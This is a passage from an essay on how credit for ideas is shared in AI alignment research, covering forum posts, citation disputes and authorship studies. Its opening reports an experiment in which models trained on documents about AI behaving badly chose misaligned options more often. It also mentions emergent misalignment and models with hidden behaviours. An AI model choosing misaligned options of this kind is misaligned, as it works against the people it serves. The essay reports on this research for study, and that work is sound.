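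In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report what they call the first controlled study of the hypothesis. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models whose training text differed in what it said about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the text came from documents that other AI models had written for the study, describing AI systems that behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

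The team then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in 4,174 situations, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. Some questions covered the same situations as the added documents. The team kept the other situations out of the documents to see whether any effect would spread. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

| Training text | Situations in the added documents | Other situations |
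|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones. The extra documents about bad behaviour made no difference on the held-back questions. They also did no lasting harm in this set-up. After all four models had the same further training in helpfulness and safety, the one trained on these documents chose misaligned options less often than the ordinary model. The good examples did have a lasting effect. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on them chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

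These results support Turner's general idea that what a model reads about AI affects how it behaves. They give weaker support to the alarming version, that writing about dangerous AI helps create it. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting, and the team couldn't afford to repeat the training to measure how much the results vary by chance.

#### What the acknowledgments add

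In the main text, Tice and colleagues cite Turner for the term "self-fulfilling misalignment". They go much further in the acknowledgments, where they say that essays by Turner, nostalgebraist, Janus and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, none of whom is an author, heavily influenced their interest in the subject and several aspects of the experimental design. They add that the paper "would not have materialised without these essays."

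This acknowledgment is about as warm as a forum writer could get, and it includes Janus, whom Shanahan and colleagues left out of theirs. But the team used almost the same sentence about the organisations whose free software and data it had relied on, so "would not have materialised" covers several kinds of help. The team also doesn't specify which essay influenced which part of the design.

That matters because Turner wasn't the first of the four to raise the question. Carlsmith had asked in December 2024 whether a model's deceptive behaviour might come from discussions of scheming and AI risk, and Janus's "Simulators" dates from 2022. Turner gave the idea the name that the paper uses and proposed a programme of tests whose first two steps resemble what the team did. Among other remedies, he had discussed leaving misalignment scenarios out of the training data, which is close to what the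 team did with its filtered model.

The paper acknowledges four sources, so no single originator was an obvious choice for authorship. The experiment also took a lot of work. The team had to write the questions, produce nearly 15 million documents and check the results, and each full training run took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip. A citation plus a specific acknowledgment seems about right for Turner, but the acknowledgment won't show up in a citation count, where Turner's essay is one of more than a hundred references.

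### What later papers keep

The experiments on goal misgeneralization, such as the one in which an agent ran past the coin, drew on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors. It set out the theory of mesa-optimisers and the distinction that Hubinger then proposed to test in forum posts. Two later papers differ in how they treat this history.

Rohin Shah, who had suggested the name "goal misgeneralization", also led a follow-up at DeepMind, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). The paper cites both the theory and the experiments on its first page. Shah and his colleagues explain that their definition needs neither the theory's assumptions nor the experiments' reinforcement learning framework. The paper clearly credits Hubinger and his co-authors for the theory, but not for the proposal to test it, which was in the posts.

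Matthew Barnett designed the Keys and Chests game, but Shah and colleagues don't credit him. They mention the game as one of three environments in the earlier experiments, and cite only the paper that reported them. They cite two other posts from the Alignment Forum, so they can't have had a rule against citing forum posts. They probably saw the game as one item in a list and didn't trace its origin. It's a small omission in a paper about something else, but a reader would assume that the experimenters had invented the game.

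Shah and colleagues gave credit more carefully for one of their own examples, in which an agent learns to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe that it was losing points. The researchers thank Ed Hughes in their acknowledgments "for alerting us to" this example, and they cite the earlier research, co-written by Hughes, that produced the agent. Readers can therefore see what Hughes contributed, which they couldn't have learned from thanks for "helpful discussions".

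The 2026 Nature paper on emergent misalignment gives less of the history. Betley and colleagues cite the 2022 experiments when they mention goal misgeneralization as one of several known ways that models go wrong, but their 42 references include neither the 2019 theory nor any forum post. They also adapted their coding tasks from a study Hubinger led on models with hidden behaviours, and thanked him for feedback. One reference is enough for a sentence that mentions goal misgeneralization only for contrast, but anyone who follows it has to read a second paper to find Hubinger's part in the idea.

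#### When the credit goes to the wrong people

Citations have credited the idea of sandwiching less accurately. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a single numbered reference for the people who "proposed a paradigm" called sandwiching and then tested it with human participants and an imperfect language model. That description fits Bowman and colleagues. The section doesn't mention Cotra, who had proposed the experiment but not run it.

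This is a mistake rather than an omission, and Bowman and colleagues had done a lot to prevent it. But their abstract doesn't name Cotra or use the word "sandwiching". In it they write "We first present an experimental design", and their list of contributions begins with "The Sandwiching Paradigm". Someone who read only those passages could reasonably conclude that the idea was theirs. The body of the paper mentions Cotra seven times, but a mention in the abstract might have helped readers who never got that far.

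### Is this obliteration by incorporation?

The sociologist Robert K. Merton used the phrase "obliteration by incorporation" for what happens when an idea becomes so familiar that researchers use it without citing its source. In time, many of them no longer know who the source was. A biologist who mentions the double helix, for example, rarely cites Watson and Crick. The missing citation is partly a compliment, because it means the field accepts the idea.

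This doesn't describe the cases here very well. Researchers were still citing a source for the logit lens four and five years after the post. The paper on self-fulfilling misalignment is too recent for anyone to have forgotten Turner. In the Nature paper and the benchmarking paper, the writers thought the idea needed a citation, but they cited the people who had tested it.

Merton had another term, the "palimpsestic syndrome", for crediting an idea to the person who passed it on instead of the person who had it. This fits sandwiching almost exactly. Nobody collects further citations for an idea once it becomes common knowledge, but when later writers credit the wrong paper, its authors collect citations that the originator should have shared, even if they were careful to say whose idea it was, as Bowman and colleagues were.

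Some obliteration may be occurring in papers that use the logit lens without citing a source for it. Searching reference lists would miss these papers, so researchers would have to search the full text for the method itself.

#### Why citations of forum posts are hard to count

The list under nostalgebraist's post includes more than 60 forum posts and comments that link to it, the most recent from July 2026. This suggests that people have kept using the post for six years, but the list doesn't cover academic papers.

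References in papers are messier. Tice and colleagues cite Turner's essay on his own website, although it also appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They list "Simulators" under both forums and mention a third site, where it first appeared. Bowman and colleagues give only the title of Cotra's post and the words "AI Alignment Forum". A program that matches references by web address or place of publication could easily split one post into several or miss it. Any citation count for a forum post is therefore likely to be too low, and papers that credit someone else for the idea would lower it further.

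### Recognition without authorship

The person who proposes an idea can become well known for it without being an author of the paper that tests it, especially if the idea has a memorable name. *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, a Transformer magazine article on self-fulfilling misalignment, quotes Turner as a DeepMind researcher studying the subject, and he calls the problem still "pretty hypothetical".

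Even people who reject the worry refer readers to Turner. The AI Futures Project is a non-profit known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems escape human control. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, it argues that one more story has almost no effect on a model trained on nearly everything ever written. If that is wrong, it says, companies can clean up their training data, and it points readers to Turner's discussion of how. Tice and colleagues, who based one of their test questions on *AI 2027*, found that cleaning up the data did help, though adding good examples helped more.

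This kind of recognition is valuable because journalists, funders and other researchers may learn who Turner is from such articles without looking at an author list. But Turner already had a job at a leading laboratory and had published research, including *Activation Addition*, so it's hard to say how much of the attention came from the post, and a newcomer who had written it might not have received the same attention.

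nostalgebraist is a better test, because the name has no public employer or degree attached to it. Three years after the logit lens post, Belrose and colleagues were discussing their research with nostalgebraist. In 2026, Tice and colleagues acknowledged the same writer for a different essay, *The void*, published on Tumblr. That looks like a lasting reputation among people who study language models. As with Janus, though, it would be hard to use in a job application.

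Even a memorable term can be reused without credit to the person who coined it. Cotra coined "sandwiching", and the benchmarking paper uses the word without naming Cotra.

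## Have forum writers received credit that was due to earlier academic work?

Some academics think forum writers cite too little of the work they build on. Two disputes over this took place in 2023 and 2024, in the comments under widely read forum posts. Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit research group Center for AI Safety, was a leading critic in both.

A writer may omit earlier work, or may cite it and still make an idea sound newer than it is. A missing reference is easy to add, but overstated novelty is harder to correct because many readers remember the opening of a post and never look at its references.

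### The steering post and the papers before it

In May 2023, Alexander Turner's team published "Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector", the forum post that became *Activation Addition*. In a comment, Thomas Kwa called it "the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment I've seen". Kwa later judged training models on human feedback more impressive, but still ranked the post in an all-time top ten.

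Hendrycks asked for a more thorough discussion of related work. He wrote that empirical papers usually mention ten or more related works, and that it took him many minutes to find one paper he expected to see, which was in a footnote.

That paper was *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, from December 2022. Its method changes a model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model runs. Researchers fine-tune a model and record how its weights changed:

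task vector = weights after fine-tuning − weights before

edited weights = original weights + λ × task vector

The number λ sets the size and direction of the edit. For example, researchers can fine-tune a model on toxic text and then subtract the task vector to make the original model less toxic. Turner's team also took a difference and added a multiple of it, but to the activations, which change with every prompt.

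Hendrycks and others in the thread were arguing for proper credit, but they called this Ludwig Schmidt's paper. Gabriel Ilharco is its first author, and Schmidt is in the middle of the author list.

#### Was the citation missing?

Turner had described task arithmetic as a "dual" version of his own technique in an earlier post about the maze agent. The new post mentioned task arithmetic in a footnote, which Hendrycks eventually found. Turner explained that he had put some related work in footnotes so that readers would reach the results sooner.

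Hendrycks had also mistaken a break in the text for the end of the related-work section, which he thought covered only two papers. Oliver Habryka, a LessWrong moderator, counted about ten, and Turner counted 14, including some that had been in footnotes. Hendrycks accepted the correction but pointed out that the works after the break were much older, and that the closest recent work still got only one sentence.

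Habryka replied that Hendrycks's own papers were no more thorough, and gave an example with about half a sentence on each related work. Hendrycks answered that the depth of a comparison should depend on how close the other work is. He said his team had spent about half the text of another paper comparing its method with its two main rivals.

One commenter thought task arithmetic was not that close to activation addition, because it requires a lot of data and many rounds of training, while activation addition needs only a few words and one pass through the model. Hendrycks asked whether activation addition was less effective. The commenter agreed that it would be sensible for a reviewer to request a direct test, perhaps on reducing toxicity. The team later added toxicity tests to the paper but changed its claims about the results from one version to the next.

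In response, Turner gathered the related work into an appendix and added a paragraph on task arithmetic. That seems enough for a post, although Hendrycks was right that the comparison didn't belong in a footnote.

#### Steinhardt's broader objection

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the two professors on the latent knowledge paper, made a stronger argument. Posting as jsteinhardt, he first said he couldn't tell whether the post was basically the same as the task arithmetic paper, but was assuming it was. Turner replied that the two were very different and offered a clearer paragraph explaining why.

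In a longer comment, Steinhardt called the post far more thorough than nearly everything else on LessWrong. He also thought that Hendrycks had focused too much on one paper. He saw a whole family of methods that control a model by changing its internal numbers, which differ in three ways:

- Researchers can learn the direction of the change through training, or find it by simple averaging.
- They can change the weights or the activations.
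- They can work with language models or with models that process images.

Turner's team combined averaging, activations and language. Most of the earlier research was on images, so Steinhardt concluded that the team had "adapted some well-explored ideas" to a use that interested them. He objected to the sentence "Activation additions are a new way of interacting with LLMs" and took Kwa's praise as a sign that this claim could mislead people.

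Turner's defence relied on the first of these differences. The team wrote in the post that others had already steered language models by adding vectors to their activations, and cited two such papers, from 2022 and 2023. The team claimed only to be the first to find the vectors without machine optimisation, the repeated small adjustments used in training.

Steinhardt considered even this a small difference, because averaging is "more or less the same as one step of gradient descent", the standard way to train a neural network. In a simple case he is exactly right. Suppose a linear classifier starts with all its weights w at zero and learns, using the usual logistic loss, to separate equal numbers of positive and negative examples. After one step,

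w = (η / 4) × (average of positives − average of negatives)

where η is the size of the step. With one example of each kind, such as the activations for "Love" and "Hate", this points in the same direction as Turner's steering vector. But training normally takes many steps, and the earlier language-model researchers had trained their vectors for a different purpose, to make the model produce a particular output. Turner's shortcut was therefore a real difference in method, and it made experiments much faster.

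Both sides were right about different parts of the post. Its section on prior work made a narrow claim that nobody in the thread refuted, but its opening made a broader one that Steinhardt had good reason to criticise. Turner thanked him and said the comment would probably improve the post and the coming paper. Turner and colleagues write in that paper's abstract that "past work learned these steering vectors" and that their method computes them instead, so the narrow claim now appears where most readers will see it. The post still opens with the broader claim of "a new scalable way of interacting with language models".

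In the thread, a doctoral student at the University of Chicago also pointed to *Concept Algebra for Text-Controlled Vision Models*, by members of the student's laboratory. The paper presents a similar way to edit concepts in image generators and a theory of when it should work. The student wasn't surprised that forum readers didn't know the paper, because the laboratory hadn't prioritized writing a blog post about it.

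### The refusal post and *Representation Engineering*

In April 2024, a team that included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reported in a forum post that a language model's refusal of harmful requests depends on a simple feature of its internal activity. Hendrycks then posted a message from Andy Zou, the first author of *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper about reading and controlling what happens inside a model. Zou said that one section of the paper "shows exactly this". This time Hendrycks was defending his own work, as he is the last of the paper's 21 authors.

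The refusal team denied duplicating anything. They said they had drawn inspiration from *Representation Engineering*, had read the section carefully before writing, and had found that it reported a different result. Zou also pointed to a demonstration in the code released with the paper. The team hadn't known about it, and replied that it covered one prompt on one model.

Zou and Hendrycks were not satisfied; they considered the two projects extremely similar and found it highly unusual that the post never mentioned the paper. Hendrycks added that the senior researchers on the two projects had discussed it months earlier. The comment also said that knowingly leaving out the most closely related experiments "is generally considered plagiarism or citation misconduct", but acknowledged that the norms for a blog post are weaker.

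The wording of the first message was also disputed. It now ends with "This should be cited," a sentence that the refusal team says Hendrycks added after they had replied. They had been answering a charge of duplication, but someone reading the thread now could think they were refusing a reasonable request for a citation. A commenter who knew the whole team called the edit bad faith, but also thought that the team had handled credit poorly at first and corrected this when pressed.

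Nina Panickssery, who had published the Llama 2 steering paper under the name Nina Rimsky, defended the post's originality. She was not on the team, and believed that she had herself written the first post on steering a model's refusals. She listed several things the team had done that neither she nor Zou's team had, including a more thorough comparison of techniques for this problem. She agreed that a paper on the subject should cite *Representation Engineering*, but thought people should be free to post research updates without a complete literature review.

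#### What the two sides settled

The refusal team called the omission a mistake, took responsibility for it, and added a related-work section that cites *Representation Engineering* and many other papers. They also removed a "Citing this work" section to make clear the post was an informal write-up. Nanda agreed on X that the earlier paper was highly relevant and said he would cite it. Hendrycks wrote that this would resolve the matter if the coverage was fair.

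The complaint about the missing citation was therefore justified, and the team fixed the problem within days. They still denied duplicating the earlier work, and they seem to be right, because they had tested many models while the section Zou pointed to covered one. Extending an earlier result in this way is original work, but they should have cited the earlier paper from the start, especially since it had inspired the extension.

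### Is a forum post a draft or a publication?

A commenter in the steering thread compared posting on LessWrong to "submitting to a journal", as opposed to "publishing a finished paper". The commenter was almost certainly Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, because Steinhardt said he had been criticising moderation by Raemon and Habryka, and Habryka had made a different argument. On this view, Hendrycks's complaint served as peer review and Turner's edits as the revision. The commenter conceded that LessWrong lacks a good way to mark finished work, although the posts it selects each year as its best come closer.

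Public review has the advantage that anyone can read it. A LessWrong commenter who had moved there from neuroscience noted that experts discuss journal articles in private, while the discussion of a post is public. Steinhardt's objections, for example, still appear under the post he criticised.

But a journal's reviewers normally see a paper before its readers do, while everyone sees a forum post at once. LessWrong's moderators chose the steering post as one of the site's recommended posts, and Kwa praised it so highly that Steinhardt worried about the effect of the post's opening. Some readers will have judged its novelty and never come back to see the corrections.

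Steinhardt had written in an earlier comment that most LessWrong posts don't cite related work or explain how they differ from it. When he sees a familiar idea, he can't tell whether the writer has something new to add, is trying to explain the idea better, or has reinvented it without knowing, so he usually stops reading. In the steering thread, he warned that other experts had also given up on commenting, partly because of the reception that people like Hendrycks got. Hendrycks said much the same in 2024, after readers quickly voted his comment on the refusal post down to −18.

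Hendrycks accepted that a forum is a place for rough drafts, but said that a writer who expects others to cite a post has to cite related work in it. Otherwise, he argued, researchers could publish daily notes to claim ideas early, and everyone else would have to rush to keep up. He had made a similar argument in 2023, saying that priority usually goes to whoever first puts a full-length paper on a preprint server.

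The condition is fair, and "Citing this work" was a clear sign that the refusal team expected citations. The condition should probably extend to posts without such a heading, because researchers cite those too, as Bowman and colleagues did with Ajeya Cotra's proposal. Writers can't know which of their posts will be cited, but they can name the closest work they know of and say what they have added, without doing a full literature review. For example, nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens as an observation "not seen made elsewhere", which claimed no more than the writer knew.

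Hendrycks's rule about dates is less convincing. It would give no priority to Panickssery's post or Cotra's, however clearly they stated their ideas. It also works against him in one respect, because *Activation Addition* appeared as a preprint in August 2023, two months before *Representation Engineering*.

### Did safety researchers rename old ideas?

Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, made a broader charge in *EIS V*, a 2023 Alignment Forum post. He argued that people who work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, for the sake of AI safety are too isolated from academics who study the same things, and so end up repeating or renaming the academics' work.

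One of Casper's examples concerns neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Safety researchers call such neurons "polysemantic" and often explain them by superposition, the hypothesis behind the sparse autoencoder paper. Academics had already studied related problems under the names "entanglement" and "disentanglement". Casper said the difference in vocabulary had confused and limited him. He also thought the academic work had produced useful methods for building more interpretable models, while the safety community had not.

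In the comments, one reader replied that it is normal in science for different groups to have their own terms for the same subject, and that complaints about missing citations are almost a running joke in academia. Another reply was that restating an old idea in new terms can be productive. Casper answered that isolation is usually harmful and that he saw no such benefit in these cases. He criticized some influential early papers for their references, and also because he thought they had started a line of research that led to confusion and redundant work.

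The example is only partly convincing. "Polysemantic" may well be a new word for an old observation, but superposition is a specific explanation of it, and a new hypothesis can reasonably have a new name. Casper's practical point still holds, since a student who searches only for "superposition" is likely to miss the research on disentanglement.

A commenter on *EIS V* who agreed with Casper suggested causal scrubbing as another possible case. This method for testing explanations of how a model works came from a 2022 forum post. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts had been publishing closely related research, and the commenter wondered whether the safety community had repeated some of it. The commenter admitted they hadn't looked closely, so the suggestion still needs checking.

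The two groups have since worked together more. Casper and Geiger both co-wrote the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the safety organisation Apollo Research. Working together makes the same kind of oversight less likely, though it doesn't settle who should have cited whom in 2022.

### How a later paper shared out the credit

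Academics can now give their own account of where steering came from. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared steering with other ways of controlling language models. Most of the team is at Stanford, and it includes Geiger and Potts. In an appendix, they set out a short history of steering in order to "properly cite where these ideas came from":

| Period | Work | Contribution, according to Wu and colleagues |
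|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | Several papers on word vectors | Showed that directions in a model's internal space can stand for concepts |
| 2016 | Larsen and colleagues | First used a difference between averages to steer an image generator |
| 2022 | Subramani and colleagues | Proposed steering vectors for language models, found by training |
| 2023 | Turner, Mini and colleagues | Used steering on an agent in a maze |
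| From late 2023 | Zou, Li, Turner, Marks, Rimsky and their colleagues | Used variations on the approach for AI safety |

This history largely supports Steinhardt. The averaging technique came from research on images, and steering vectors for language models came from academics who published a year before Turner's post. Wu and colleagues also cite two forum posts for the maze research and include causal scrubbing in a list of related methods, after Geiger's earlier work.

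Wu and colleagues give Turner's team a little less credit than it earned. They date *Activation Addition* to 2024 because they cite a revised version, and they don't cite the May 2023 post about GPT-2-XL. This makes Turner's work on language models seem to come after *Representation Engineering*, although both the post and the first preprint came before it. They also leave out the team's narrow claim to have been first to steer a language model without training the vectors.

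Academics don't always get full credit either. Wu and colleagues cite Marks and Tegmark (2024) for the averaging method in the main text, and mention only in the appendix that Larsen's team had used it eight years earlier. Cotra, a forum writer, lost credit for sandwiching in much the same way.

#### Was steering worth the praise?

*AXBENCH* also bears on how much credit anyone should get for steering. Wu and colleagues tried to make two Google models bring up 500 concepts while following ordinary instructions. Another model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made it zero.

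Asking the model in words to include the concept worked better than every steering method. The best steering method, which the team had developed and trained themselves, did better than averaging. This suggests that the difference between training a vector and averaging one matters in practice, as Turner had maintained, although here it favours training. The results also make Kwa's first reaction look too generous, at least about steering as a practical tool. Turner was more cautious and wrote in the same thread that activation additions might make only superficial changes of style.

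### Which charges held up?

| Charge | Type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The steering post said too little about task arithmetic | Citation present but hard to find | Mostly resolved when Turner expanded the discussion |
| The steering post presented steering as new | Overstated novelty | Partly resolved: the paper's abstract is more precise, but the post's opening is not |
| The refusal post didn't mention *Representation Engineering* | Missing citation | Resolved |
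| The refusal post duplicated *Representation Engineering* | Overstated novelty | Disputed, with the better evidence on the refusal team's side |
| Safety researchers renamed or repeated academic work | Both | Unresolved, and stronger for some examples than for others |

The forum writers dealt with the complaints about citations quickly, and more openly than most journals would have required. Steinhardt's charge of over-credit is the best supported, because the opening of the steering post made it easy to credit Turner's team with a general approach that academics had already developed. The excess credit came mainly from other forum readers. Two years later, Wu and colleagues wrote a history that credits Turner's team along with many others and, if anything, gives the team slightly too little credit.

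## What do large studies of authorship show about ideas and execution?

The alignment papers discussed so far are too few to show how people who supply ideas usually fare. Researchers who study science have examined thousands of author lists, and in some cases millions, and found that senior people do more of the conceptual work and junior people do more of the experiments. That pattern fits the professors and mentors in alignment research better than it fits forum writers, who may have an idea but no laboratory, students or place in the author list.

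### Tracing writers through their LaTeX commands

In *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, Pei, Yang and Wu (2025) used LaTeX macros to estimate who had written what. Many researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science write their papers in LaTeX, a typesetting system that lets them define their own shorthand commands, called macros. They tend to reuse these macros from paper to paper. Pei and colleagues collected the source files of 1.6 million arXiv papers from 1991 to 2023 and listed the macros each author had used.

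To analyse a co-written paper, they compared its macros with each author's list. A macro on two authors' lists counted for both. Each author's share of the writing was then

share = that author's matching macros / total matches for all the authors

In their example, a 2012 paper by Huber and Lindner contained 8 macros from Huber's list and 40 from Lindner's. Huber's estimated share is 8/48, or 1/6, and Lindner's is 5/6. The method produced estimates for 730,914 papers, fewer than half of those collected.

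Pei and colleagues checked the estimates against 469 self-reported contributions in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*. Precision was 0.87, meaning 87% of the people identified from the macros had reported writing the paper. Recall was 0.71, so the method missed 29% of those who had reported writing. The team also used editing histories from Overleaf, an online LaTeX editor, to rank authors by their number of edits. This ranking had a correlation of 0.6 with the macro-based one, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The Overleaf result is encouraging, but it is based on two papers and 14 author records.

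Across 411,808 papers, first authors concentrated on technical sections, such as methods, experiments and results, while last authors concentrated on conceptual ones, such as the introduction and discussion.

The team measured how each author's own writing was spread across the sections, not who wrote most of each section. Suppose a first author contributes 40 macros, 10 of them in the introduction, and a last author contributes 6, 3 of them in the introduction. The last author put a larger share of their macros in the introduction, half compared with a quarter, but the first author still contributed more to it.

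The method also measures who wrote the text, not who had the idea. A professor can write the introduction to a paper based on a student's idea, and the method would miss someone who proposed the experiment in a forum post but wrote none of the paper. It may also attribute too much of a paper to senior authors and too little to newcomers, who have fewer earlier papers to match. That is a serious drawback for alignment, where a fellow's paper may be their first on arXiv.

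Pei and colleagues didn't test who receives recognition either. They suggest that authors who do technical work may get less recognition than colleagues who do theoretical work, but they leave testing this to future research.

Their data include 76,749 computer science papers from 1994 to 2020, the group here closest to alignment research. The first author wrote the most in these papers, and the estimated shares declined along the author list, which fits the field's convention. The team doesn't report separate results for alignment papers.

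### Who conceives, and who performs?

Contribution statements give more direct evidence because authors report in them whether they helped to conceive a study. *Contributorship and division of labor in knowledge production* (Larivière, Desrochers and colleagues, 2016) analysed 87,002 articles from the PLOS journals, which require such statements. Almost 88% of the articles were in biomedical research or clinical medicine. The team estimated each author's seniority from the years since their first publication.

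| Task | Share of authors credited with it | Average years since first publication |
|---|---|---|
| Conceived and designed the experiments | 45.6% | 13.2 |
| Contributed materials or tools | 34.8% | 12.7 |
| Wrote the paper | 45.5% | 12.6 |
| Analysed the data | 50.6% | 10.5 |
| Performed the experiments | 49.3% | 6.8 |

People who conceived experiments had been publishing for about twice as long as people who performed them. Many authors did both, so the two groups overlap. First authors did more than 82% of the listed tasks on average, and last authors did 60% to 68%, depending on the discipline.

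Authors credited with only one task had most often performed experiments, and few had only conceived the study. People who have ideas may nearly always go on to do other work, or teams may leave out those who don't. The contribution statements don't show which is true because they cover only people who became authors. Larivière and colleagues cite earlier studies that found evidence of missing authors in 8–11% of biomedical articles and of undeserving authors in 18–19%, but these figures don't show how many of the missing authors had supplied an idea.

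The PLOS form also has a single box for "conceived and designed the experiments". Evan Hubinger's general proposal for a goal misgeneralization experiment and Lee Sharkey's choice of CoinRun would both go in that box. The CRediT roles at least separate conceptualization from methodology.

#### What changes as teams grow?

*The Division of Labor in Teams* (Haeussler and Sauermann, 2016) examined how the division of labour varied with team size in 12,995 *PLOS ONE* papers with 83,727 authors. In teams of two, 90% of the authors helped with the writing and 63% performed experiments. In teams of 20, 32% helped with the writing and 51% performed experiments. The share who helped conceive the research fell much as the share who wrote did. One explanation Haeussler and Sauermann offer is that a large project needs more people to run experiments but not many more to plan the work.

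Someone who joins a large team is thus less likely to influence the idea. *Scientists are more specialized in larger and interdisciplinary teams* (2020), a summary of the later journal version, reports that the share of authors who specialise in one or a few tasks levels off at about 30% in teams of 15. It also reports that women were more likely to run experiments than to do conceptual work. If teams undervalue experimental work, women would lose more credit than men.

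The working paper found less division of labour in interdisciplinary projects, but the published version found more. Neither result is a good basis for conclusions about alignment, which mixes computer science with philosophy and other fields.

#### Can readers rely on the statements?

Haeussler and Sauermann warn that powerful team members may negotiate credit for work they didn't do. Contribution statements also give only a yes or no for each task, as do CRediT roles without a "lead" or "supporting" label. *How do research faculty in the biosciences evaluate paper authorship criteria?* cites a survey in which almost two-thirds of authors didn't entirely agree with the contribution recorded for them.

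Even an accurate contribution statement may not change who gets the credit. Haeussler and Sauermann also surveyed more than 6,000 corresponding authors. *Authors' contributions to studies often unclear* (The Hospitalist, 2017) reports that respondents found the statements useful for learning about individual authors' skills but still relied on author order to judge who deserved most of the credit.

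Author order sometimes reflects who had the idea, but usually along with other contributions. *Authorship decision-making in the field of orthopedic surgery and sports medicine*, a survey of authors, found that the person who provided the concept, supervision and overall responsibility was listed last in 61.4% of studies. Readers can't tell from the last position which of the three contributions earned it, and the figure doesn't cover people who supplied only the concept.

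### Teams with many leaders and teams with few

Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, grouped the activities in 89,575 contribution statements by how often the same person did them. Conceiving, designing, supervising, interpreting and writing tended to go together, and the team called these leading. Performing experiments, collecting data and analysing it formed a second group, direct support. Commenting, discussing and editing belonged to a third, indirect support. From this they calculated a lead ratio for each paper:

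L = authors who did any leading / all authors

The average ratio was about 0.4. Most papers have no contribution statement, so Xu and colleagues trained a model to estimate the ratio from information such as the authors' career age and earlier publications. Its estimates correlated at 0.66 with the ratios calculated from actual statements. They then applied the model to 16.4 million papers published between 1950 and 2015.

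Xu and colleagues found that teams with a high ratio, which they call flat, produced more novel papers and received more citations over the long term, while hierarchical teams received more citations in the first ten years. Leaders of hierarchical teams published more papers than leaders of flat teams, but supporting members of hierarchical teams published fewer than those of flat teams. These patterns held when the same scientist moved between teams of the same size. But Xu and colleagues say the causes remain unclear, and a scientist may well choose a different kind of team for a different kind of project.

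Alignment papers vary widely by this measure. Rough ratios for three of them, worked out from their contribution statements, are:

| Paper | Authors who did any leading | L |
|---|---|---|
| Goal misgeneralization, official version | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| Emergent misalignment, *Nature* version | 5 of 9 | 0.56 |
| Scalable oversight at Anthropic | At most 9 of 47 | At most 0.19 |

The third paper's figure is low because the team credited 38 people only with developing models or infrastructure. The three papers show that it would be a mistake to assume one typical division of labour for the field, but not whether flat teams do better alignment research.

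A high ratio doesn't mean that a team treated its originators well, either. Ajeya Cotra proposed the scalable oversight experiment and Matthew Barnett designed Keys and Chests, but neither is listed as an author, so neither affects the ratio. All the studies of contribution statements miss such people, and none reports on alignment papers separately. To count the missing originators, researchers would have to trace each paper's idea back to forum posts and conversations.

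### Do famous people get credit for other people's ideas?

The studies above describe who did the work, while the sociologist Robert K. Merton examined who gets the recognition. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), he argued that eminent scientists receive too much credit for their contributions and unknown scientists too little for comparable ones. He named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have receive more.

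His evidence came largely from Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. One laureate in medicine often left his name off joint papers because readers would otherwise assume the idea was his. Others listed their colleagues first, though one doubted that this helped: "If my name is last, people will credit me anyway for the whole thing".

Another laureate told a story much closer to the forum cases. A scientist had an idea for an experiment but couldn't find anyone to run it. Other people later ran it, became famous and won the Nobel Prize. The laureate thought that if someone had agreed to run it earlier, they could have published together and the scientist would have been famous. "As it is, he's a footnote," the laureate said. The laureate introduced the story as a case of two people having the same idea, so the winners may have come up with it independently.

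The laureates' accounts are more credible because they had little reason to exaggerate a bias that benefited them. But interviews can't measure the size of this bias. It may also fade, since several laureates said that junior co-authors get their share of the credit if they go on to do good work of their own. Merton also thought that science benefits from the extra readers a famous name attracts.

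In a note to a 1973 reprint of "The Matthew Effect in Science", Robert Merton acknowledged that he had used so much of Harriet Zuckerman's material that she should have been a coauthor.

The Matthew effect favours people with a reputation, whatever their role. On the role-play paper, it would favour Murray Shanahan, an established professor, over Janus, whose post supplied the simulator idea. But the originator can be better known. Alexander Turner was already well known to forum readers when Tice and colleagues tested the idea of self-fulfilling misalignment, and some of those readers may think of the result as his. Merton's theory therefore doesn't predict that people with ideas will always lose credit to people who run experiments.

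### Why would a field adopt an order that ignores contribution?

Senior researchers often accept last place in the author list even when they contributed most. *The evolution of scientific credit* (Handfield and Zollman, 2026) uses game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to explain how this custom could arise. In its game, two players, Junior and Senior, can improve their work by combining it. Before they start, and without knowing who will contribute more, each proposes either a contribution rule, which puts the larger contributor first, or a fixed rule, which always puts Junior first and Senior last.

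| Junior proposes | Senior proposes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution rule | Contribution rule | They collaborate |
| Fixed rule | Fixed rule | They collaborate |
| Contribution rule | Fixed rule | Each is willing to give way, so they toss a coin and collaborate |
| Fixed rule | Contribution rule | Both may claim first place, so they don't collaborate |

The players want credit, which the scientific community assigns by looking at the author order and estimating who did what. There is a small chance that the community mistakenly gives all the credit to the first author, and another that it mistakenly gives it all to Senior, which is the Matthew effect. The players care about the rule because of the bias toward first authors, which makes Junior prefer the fixed rule and Senior prefer the contribution rule.

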